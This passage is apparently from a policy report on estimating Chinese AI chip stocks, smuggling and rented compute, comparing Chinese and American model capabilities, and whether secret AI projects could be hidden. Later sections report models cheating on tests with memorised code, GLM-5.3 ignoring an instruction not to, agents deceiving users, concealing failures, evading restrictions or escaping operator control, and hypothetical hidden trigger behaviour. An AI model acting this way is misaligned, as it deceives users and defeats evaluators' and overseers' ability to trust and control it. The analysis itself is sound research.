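The last row matters because chips handle shorter numbers faster, and Epoch believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Some errors could also combine. Huawei chips at 20 per cent of their maximum speed would perform about 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> 16-bit operations, while the newer American chips at 40 per cent would perform about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> 8-bit operations, so an analyst who knew the power supply exactly could still be wrong by a factor of ten. The site may also have spent those 90 days serving customers, in which case it did no training.

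The same arithmetic is more reliable for showing what a site could not have done. Even with Colossus 2's mix of chips, 8-bit numbers and no time lost to waiting, a 10 MW site could not reach 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. Better chips will gradually raise the number of operations a site of that size can perform.

### Adding up China's chips

The other method counts chips without looking at buildings. An analyst adds the chips a country has made to those it has imported or smuggled in, then subtracts the ones that have failed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, does most of this for China and also counts chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet.

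| Source | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total ranges from roughly the sum of the low figures to the sum of the high figures, which assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the total is probably more certain than the table suggests. The total is also slightly too high, because ChinaTalk does not subtract worn-out chips. Smuggled chips may be harder to keep running, since Nvidia would not service large clusters of them.

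Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. But counting these chips in H100-equivalents can mislead. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20 chips, a model it designed to comply with American export controls, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 for running a trained model.

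A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing China needs to train its models and serve their users. It also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two writers say they compared notes only after finishing. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in its figure only to within a factor of ten.

One reader of the first article cited a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official was counting 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if he was counting 8-bit operations. The 16-bit figure is close to the 1.8 million implied by ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China.

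### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Chinese AI chip production vary widely. US officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, put that year's shipments at 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated production at 800,000.

Some of the gap may come from what each side counted as Chinese production. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found a processor made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, so an estimate based only on Chinese factories would have been far lower.

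Memory is also the main uncertainty for 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories can make only in small quantities. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 assumes that Huawei will use up its stock of foreign memory, smuggle in some more, and fit about half the chips with an inferior type. The 1.5 million chips would have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to produce.

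IFP's estimate is much lower, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, as quoted by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk counts the similar B200 as about 2.5 H100s. If the same ratio applies to the B300, IFP's range is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of it is less than half of Epoch's estimate.

The difference between IFP's and Epoch's estimates could change a decision about exports. According to IFP, the United States could allow the sale of up to a million chips to China under a 2026 rule, mostly Nvidia H200s. IFP calculates that these would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so on Epoch's estimate the million chips would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's output.

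### Estimating what smugglers carry

The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. Shell companies may buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. Or smugglers may set up a real cloud computing company as a front, order large numbers of chips directly from manufacturers, and re-export some of them.

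The researchers did not know how many fronts existed or how much each one ordered, so they gave every unknown quantity a range of plausible values, based on reported cases where possible. A computer picked a random value from each range, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. The median is the middle result. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how uncertain the total is given those ranges, but it doesn't test whether the ranges are sensible.

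Some independent evidence suggested a large number of smuggled chips. Six news organisations had reported large-scale smuggling, and CNAS found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Together, the advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that these figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates to reach this figure. The first, based on chips that reportedly disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers, had a median of about 530,000. The second, based on the number and size of dealers inside China, had a median of about 700,000.

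The estimate of missing chips starts from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to ship servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly cannot account for about 50,000 chips. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

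Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling nobody has noticed. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with 25 per cent as its middle guess, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest similar rates. A count of 300,000 reported chips would imply a total of 375,000 if they had detected 80 per cent, and 3 million if they had detected 10 per cent. Epoch acknowledges that it can't tell from the evidence which is closer.

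A single new case can therefore shift the results. When ChinaTalk added the Super Micro indictment to its simulation, its median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. The three published estimates broadly agree, but this is only modest confirmation because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch based much of its dealer model on CNAS's work.

### Customs records, contracts and trackers

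Customs records can provide evidence of chip smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nuclear inspectors compare plants' shipping records in the same way. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

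Chinese institutions sometimes publish records of their own purchases. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a report by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. A state-owned telecommunications institute, for example, bought four A100s, a model the United States has restricted since 2022. The chips were often buried in large orders for many products, and small regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia equipment handled many of the sales.

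The count of 56 chips is almost useless for judging the scale of smuggling, which the other estimates put in the hundreds of thousands of chips. C4ADS (2026) acknowledges in its full report that it almost certainly missed most of the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents. The contracts are valuable because they name buyers, which a simulation cannot do.

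American investigators have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to a Reuters report summarised in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server trade said they knew of it. The trackers could help to convict a smuggler, but because investigators tracked only shipments they already suspected, the share of tracked servers that reached China would be a poor guide to the share of all servers that did.

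CNAS proposes that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China, and that the United States require owners abroad to use it regularly. If most owners complied, the government would know which chips had gone missing instead of guessing how many. The software would reveal nothing about Huawei-made chips, and smugglers would have a strong motive to defeat it.

### Compute rented abroad

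A Chinese company can use chips without owning them or bringing them into China by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. American rules generally allow this if the customer is not on a sanctions list and the use is not prohibited. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get about a million H100-equivalents this way, more than from any other source. The estimate depends heavily on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

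The potential supply is much larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that customers can rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. The cloud companies know at least who pays them, but outsiders don't. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their computing power served companies based in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made providers check their customers' identities, but in 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling for the government to put it into effect.

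ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs, because sending data over long distances takes too long. This delay is a good reason to doubt that a company could combine chips scattered across many countries for one training run. It matters less for training on a single large cluster abroad, where the chips are close together and the developer only has to deliver the data and collect the result. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story.

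Renting also makes a country's share of AI computing power harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its customs-based estimate, which follows chips to their destination and includes those China makes, is about 10 per cent. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, which includes rented chips, would be about 14 per cent of its world total of 20 million. Officials who want to know what AI models China could train need a figure that includes rented chips, but that kind of figure is the least certain.

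### The errors beside those of nuclear accounting

The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent (one standard deviation) for a plant that reprocesses plutonium. By the same measure, the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of a single data centre's power is about 30 per cent, and for smuggled chips it is a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

The more important comparison is between the uncertainty and an amount worth worrying about. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the 90 per cent range is about 263 kg wide, or 33 significant quantities. Epoch's range for smuggled chips is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough to fill 19 sites like the 100 MW one in the example. By this measure, the AI estimate looks no worse than the nuclear one. But nobody has shown that 70,000 chips, roughly the number at one such site, is the amount that makes a project dangerous,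 and smuggled chips are useful for a large training run only if someone gathers enough of them in one place.

The nuclear figure also applies only to declared material in a plant that inspectors can enter. Smuggled chips are more like undeclared material, for which the IAEA has no comparable margin of error.

Inspectors can reduce the measurement error in plutonium accounts by calibrating their instruments or measuring again. The uncertainty about smuggled chips instead comes from guesses about how many have gone unseen, and rerunning a simulation doesn't make those guesses more accurate.

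The figure of 50,000 missing chips in the Megaspeed case came from a simple stocktake, which required access to the company's sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at those sites, according to reporting that Epoch quotes. IAEA inspectors do the same kind of count in a store of sealed cans, but a foreign intelligence service could not do one in a Chinese data centre without an inside source or China's permission.

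## How can a foreign model's capabilities be judged?

The best way to judge an AI model is to run it and set it difficult tasks. American and British officials can do this with leading Chinese models because the developers publish the weights. Even so, most estimates of how far these models trail American ones range from about four to eight months. When a developer keeps a model private, analysts must rely on weaker evidence, such as the compute available for training it.

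### Why compute is not enough

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how much compute went into training each model. Its figures for six models show only a loose connection between score and training compute.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
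| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points more than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, slightly outscored the American Grok 4 with little more than 1 per cent as much training compute. Epoch labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if that figure were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have needed far less.

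Better algorithms and data account for some of this. DeepSeek's score rose by 13 points in a year, while its estimated training compute rose by only about a quarter. Developers can also improve an existing model through post-training, without repeating the pre-training run. *GLM-5.3*, an account of that model's release by the software company noze, reports that Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, says the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. An analyst waiting for signs of another large pre-training run could have missed the improvement.

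Estimates of training compute also leave out compute that another company paid for. A model distilled from another company's stronger model benefits from the compute used to train the stronger one. The estimates also exclude the compute a model uses when it reasons at length before answering.

Knowing how much compute a country has is still useful, because compute limits how many experiments developers can run and how many copies of a finished model can work at once. But the amount of compute doesn't show whether a particular model can break into a bank's computer systems.

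### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, evaluates Chinese models, as instructed in the 2025 AI Action Plan. In its first evaluation, in September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but behind the leading American models.

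CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering five fields. It had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The table shows six of the nine, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for comparison. The results for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
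|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths for schools | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair real software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |

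The Chinese models do about as well as the American ones on maths and science. They are far behind on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI wrote, and DeepSeek's model is also far behind on ARC-AGI-2, where CAISI used questions that are not public.

CAISI turns the scores into a single measure with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

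p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model therefore has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success would be about 14 to 1, which is a 93 per cent chance.

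By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models that were only two months old. Both sets of results could be accurate, because DeepSeek chose different benchmarks. CAISI reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond and found the larger differences on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. The eight-month figure is an average across fields in which the gap varies widely, and weighting them differently would change it.

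CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, imply a shorter gap. The model's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, then four months old.

The US government has a stake in the results of these tests. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check the results. But CAISI has since reported shorter gaps, and the British government's testers used their own tasks and reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's cyber ability.

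### British tests of cyber ability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It found a gap of four to seven months.

Some of the tests were short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 would normally need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

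UK AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when released. On this test, DeepSeek therefore trailed the frontier by more than the headline range suggests.

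UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it had only a few of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. No one was defending the networks, so a model that succeeded might still fail against a well-protected company.

UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up in cyber. The institute warns that the results don't measure other capabilities. They also don't show when open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were unusually large advances in April 2026. The institute aims to persuade organisations to use the gap to improve their defences.

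*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American institutes' joint tests of Moonshot AI's next model. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so for about 20.

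Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. An average score can hide such a success. The nine failures would matter to a company that wanted to use the model, but they matter less to an attacker, who can keep trying.

### Why the estimates of the gap differ

| Estimate | What the testers compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
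| IFP, August 2026 | Chinese and open-weight models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is partly the result of a generous rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. To judge this, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It treated the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight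 model to have the higher main score, the estimate would have been six months.

Epoch also needs enough public results to score a model, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, tried to measure this effect. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open one to pass each threshold. Public benchmarks seemed to understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four-month estimate would give the eight months that CAISI and IFP report, although the match may be a coincidence.

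Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Researchers often run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a poorly configured service may make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled.

The date matters too, because the gap grows between Chinese releases and shrinks when a new Chinese model comes out. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Four and eight months are both within that range, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests, rules and dates.

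All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government preparing for an attack would rather know how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and notes that it has to be forecast. If American developers have just made a large advance, their rivals might need much longer to catch up than the last measured gap. They might need less time if they can copy the advance.

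How capable GLM-5.3 appears depends heavily on the task. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that American government testers estimated that it lagged by about four months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for its own Mythos. In a series of longer attacks set by Irregular, a security research firm, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

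In a report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party used a comparison with Mythos Preview to argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cyber capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable for writing attacks on individual software flaws, but Irregular's results suggest that American models still have a larger lead in attacks with many stages.

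### Scores that are too low or too high

Testers can underestimate a model by failing to draw out its best performance. AI researchers call efforts to draw it out elicitation. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on maths, it used a short instruction that Z.ai recommended for formatting the answers. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

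Foreign armed forces or criminals could get much more out of a model by giving it more time, building software to help it, or training it further on the task they care about. The same model can perform very differently depending on the help it gets. On CyberGym, a benchmark that noze describes, GPT-4.1 succeeded 3 per cent of the time with the least information about the software flaw and 17 per cent with the most.

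Refusals can also make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI therefore asked American companies to switch off the outer layer of their safety systems for its capability tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 usually refused openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to develop an attack when CAISI presented it as a technical task. A tester who asked only the malicious questions might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't help. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

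Developers can make a model look better than it is by training it for well-known benchmarks, or by accidentally including the answers in its training data. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained it for.

Keeping the test questions secret helps, but it isn't enough if the model has already seen the material they are based on. Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successes Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can find the flaw by spotting what has changed. This method would not help it find an unknown flaw in a program it had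 never seen.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese developers.

METR, an American research group, found an extreme example of this uncertainty in an American model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Even with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated in June 2026 that the model's time horizon was anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Testers who count cheating as failure may miss tasks that the model could have done honestly, while those who count it as success credit the model with work it didn't do.

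A model's successes are usually stronger evidence of its capabilities than its failures. If GLM-5.3 writes an attack that works on real software, nobody has to ask whether it memorised a benchmark. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, had published security fixes that users had not yet received, and the model used them to build working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. A failure shows only that one group of testers, with one method and budget, did not get the model to succeed.

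### Behaviour that tests miss

A capability test shows what a model can do when someone asks. A government may also want to know what the model does when nobody is checking, or whether its developer has trained it to behave differently in certain situations. For example, a model might write secure code for most users but leave a flaw when the instructions mention a particular organisation. Testers would probably find this only if they happened to mention that organisation. Having the model's weights does not solve the problem, because nobody can read a hidden instruction in billions of numbers the way a programmer could in ordinary software.

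The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect such differences in Chinese models. That possibility is a reason to test the models more carefully, but it isn't evidence that they have hidden behaviours.

The evidence of more ordinary faults is better. In September 2026 Reuters identified at least 20 studies in which AI agents built on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control, as some American agents had.

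### What distillation shows

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had collected answers from American models through fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries that hid who was asking. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way, and add that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models.

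The accounts are good evidence that the developers took the answers, but they do not show how much the answers helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers. Better algorithms and the developers' own data also contributed, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects from those of the answers.

The origin of a model's ability makes little difference to the immediate danger, because an attack on a bank works equally well whether the model learned the method from another model or from its developer's own training. But the origin does help predict how the developer will progress. A laboratory that depends on copying may stay a few months behind American companies, and fall further behind if they block its accounts, while one that makes its own discoveries could overtake them.

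Distillation might also leave a recognisable pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's poor results in exploit development. American companies make their public models refuse many such requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming. However, the results could also be weak because Moonshot AI focused on other subjects.

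The House committees and IFP both want the government to act against distillation, so they have a reason to stress it. The committees also want to promote American open-weight models and find out where American businesses use Chinese ones. IFP sees action against distillation and tighter export controls on chips as ways to extend the American lead. It also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

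### From capability to military use

A Chinese model can be good without the Chinese armed forces using it. The procurement notices that military units publish are one source of evidence of military use. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were prominent among the winners, but many younger private companies also won contracts.

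These notices can show which units want AI, what they want it for and who supplies it, but not whether the product works or whether soldiers use it. China doesn't publish its most sensitive purchases, so analysts may see a lot about logistics software but very little about weapons. A unit that downloads an open-weight model may not need a contract, so a missing record is poor evidence that the unit isn't using AI.

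The House committees pay particular attention to Zhipu, now Z.ai, which is on the US Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions. Their report has an annex on the company and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and a second, classified annex. If the Chinese military is a customer, the tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 give at least a rough idea of what it can use. But military programmers could have improved the models since, and outsiders would not know.

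Open-weight models also spread to people with no connection to China's government. In September and October 2026, attackers broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attackers used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If accurate, these reports are evidence that the model is useful in real attacks, but not that China directed them.

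### Models that outsiders cannot test

The tests by CAISI and UK AISI depend on Chinese companies' willingness to publish their best work. Some already don't publish all their models. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Testers can send questions to such a service, but the company can see the questions, block the testers' accounts or change the model without telling anyone.

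UK AISI and CAISI had restricted access to Kimi K3 during their joint tests, which began before Moonshot AI had published the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark, so the score has a wider margin of error than those of the other models.

China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to the House committees. If it imposed those restrictions, American officials would lose their best evidence about Chinese AI just as the models became more dangerous.

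Even a company that publishes everything has a finished model before outsiders do. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, and a developer could wait much longer. Epoch AI notes that leading American companies also hold back some of their most capable models, so a comparison of public models may not show which country is ahead, or by how much.

An intelligence agency that obtained a laboratory's internal test results for an unreleased model would still need to know which tasks the model attempted, how much help it had, and whether the laboratory counted cheating as success. Even a genuine stolen spreadsheet that gave GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as 270 hours could badly mislead anyone who did not know how METR had scored the model.

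## Could a government hide a dangerous AI project?

A government could probably hide a small AI project for years. Hiding one large enough to compete with the leading companies would be much harder, because it would need chips, electricity and skilled people in quantities that outsiders tend to notice. Researchers disagree about whether a project small enough to hide could still be dangerous.

### What gives a large project away

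The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that sales records could lead investigators to most buyers of AI chips, because so few companies design or make the chips. The chips also need a building with a large power supply and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

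A large project also needs hundreds of skilled staff, and former colleagues may notice if several well-known researchers stop publishing at about the same time. The companies that supply transformers, cooling units and network equipment know what they delivered and can often guess what it was for. A government can try to hide any of these traces, but that usually takes more staff and contractors, who might reveal the project.

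Leaks have already pointed to activity that a company would want to keep quiet. Six people told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this. The leak gave investigators a lead but did not settle whether the story was true.

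### Where a project could hide

The simplest place to hide an AI project is in an industry that already uses the same equipment. The builders of Syria's reactor had to disguise its shape, but a covert AI site in a country full of data centres might not need a disguise, because outsiders would have no particular reason to suspect one more data centre.

A government might also spread the work over several sites. In an ordinary training run, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. This takes very fast connections, so developers put the chips close together. In dispersed training, the groups exchange much less information, so they can be far apart. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had cut the rate at which the sites must exchange data by a factor of about 100. Combining chips at distant sites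 is therefore becoming easier.

Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Developers normally prefer a few big sites, but a state breaking an agreement would have a reason to accept the inconvenience of using many small ones. Spreading the chips out makes the buildings less conspicuous but doesn't reduce the number of chips the project needs. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

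The best cover may be a well-known company, which already has chips, researchers and a good reason for having both. The company would only need to hide a particular model, or what the government was doing with it. Biopreparat used its real pharmaceutical work as cover in the same way. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether a very capable Chinese model might stay inside laboratories and ministries, so that outsiders hear only rumours about it.

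*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether an AI company could conceal that its models had begun to automate its own research. One objection it considers is that developers may need to learn from how customers use a model, which they can't do if customers never see it. A company could still learn from its older public models, so secrecy would probably slow a project rather than prevent it.

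Algorithms are the easiest part to hide. An agency that knew exactly how many chips a company had would still underestimate how capable its models were if the company had found a much more efficient way to train them and kept it secret.

### People who talk

The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. Suppose each member of a project has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of telling an outsider, regardless of what the others do. A team of 50 would have about a 22 per cent chance of a leak in a year, and a team of 500 about 92 per cent.

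Members of a real team don't decide independently whether to talk, because they face the same punishments and the same managers choose them for their loyalty. If fear keeps one engineer quiet, it probably keeps her colleagues quiet too. Biopreparat employed far more than a handful of people and still stayed mostly hidden. The illustration gives a good reason to think a government would want to keep the team small, but it is a poor way to predict when somebody will talk.

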